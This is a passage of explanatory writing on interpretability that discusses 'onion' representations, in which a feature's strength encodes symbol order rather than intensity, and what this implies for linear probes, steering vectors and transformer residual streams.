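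Even the revised version doesn't cover the onion, where the strengths encode the order of the symbols, not how much of each is present. The state (1.16, 0.4) can be written as 1.16 of *a* plus 0.4 of *b*, which fits the 2022 formula exactly. But neither a linear probe nor a fixed steering vector for a symbol can handle order encoded this way. Calling *a* and *b* features would keep the formula only by dropping the idea that a feature's strength means its intensity.

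It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. The onion appeared only in small networks on a task where symbols are always recalled in order, and larger networks learned linear codes. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they suspect similar codes could arise in them because many features must fit into a narrow residual stream. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that in some transformers a vector's length carries information about a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. Hewitt's steering vectors, which trigger different tasks at different strengths, also break the rule about length, but they may not be features the model itself uses.
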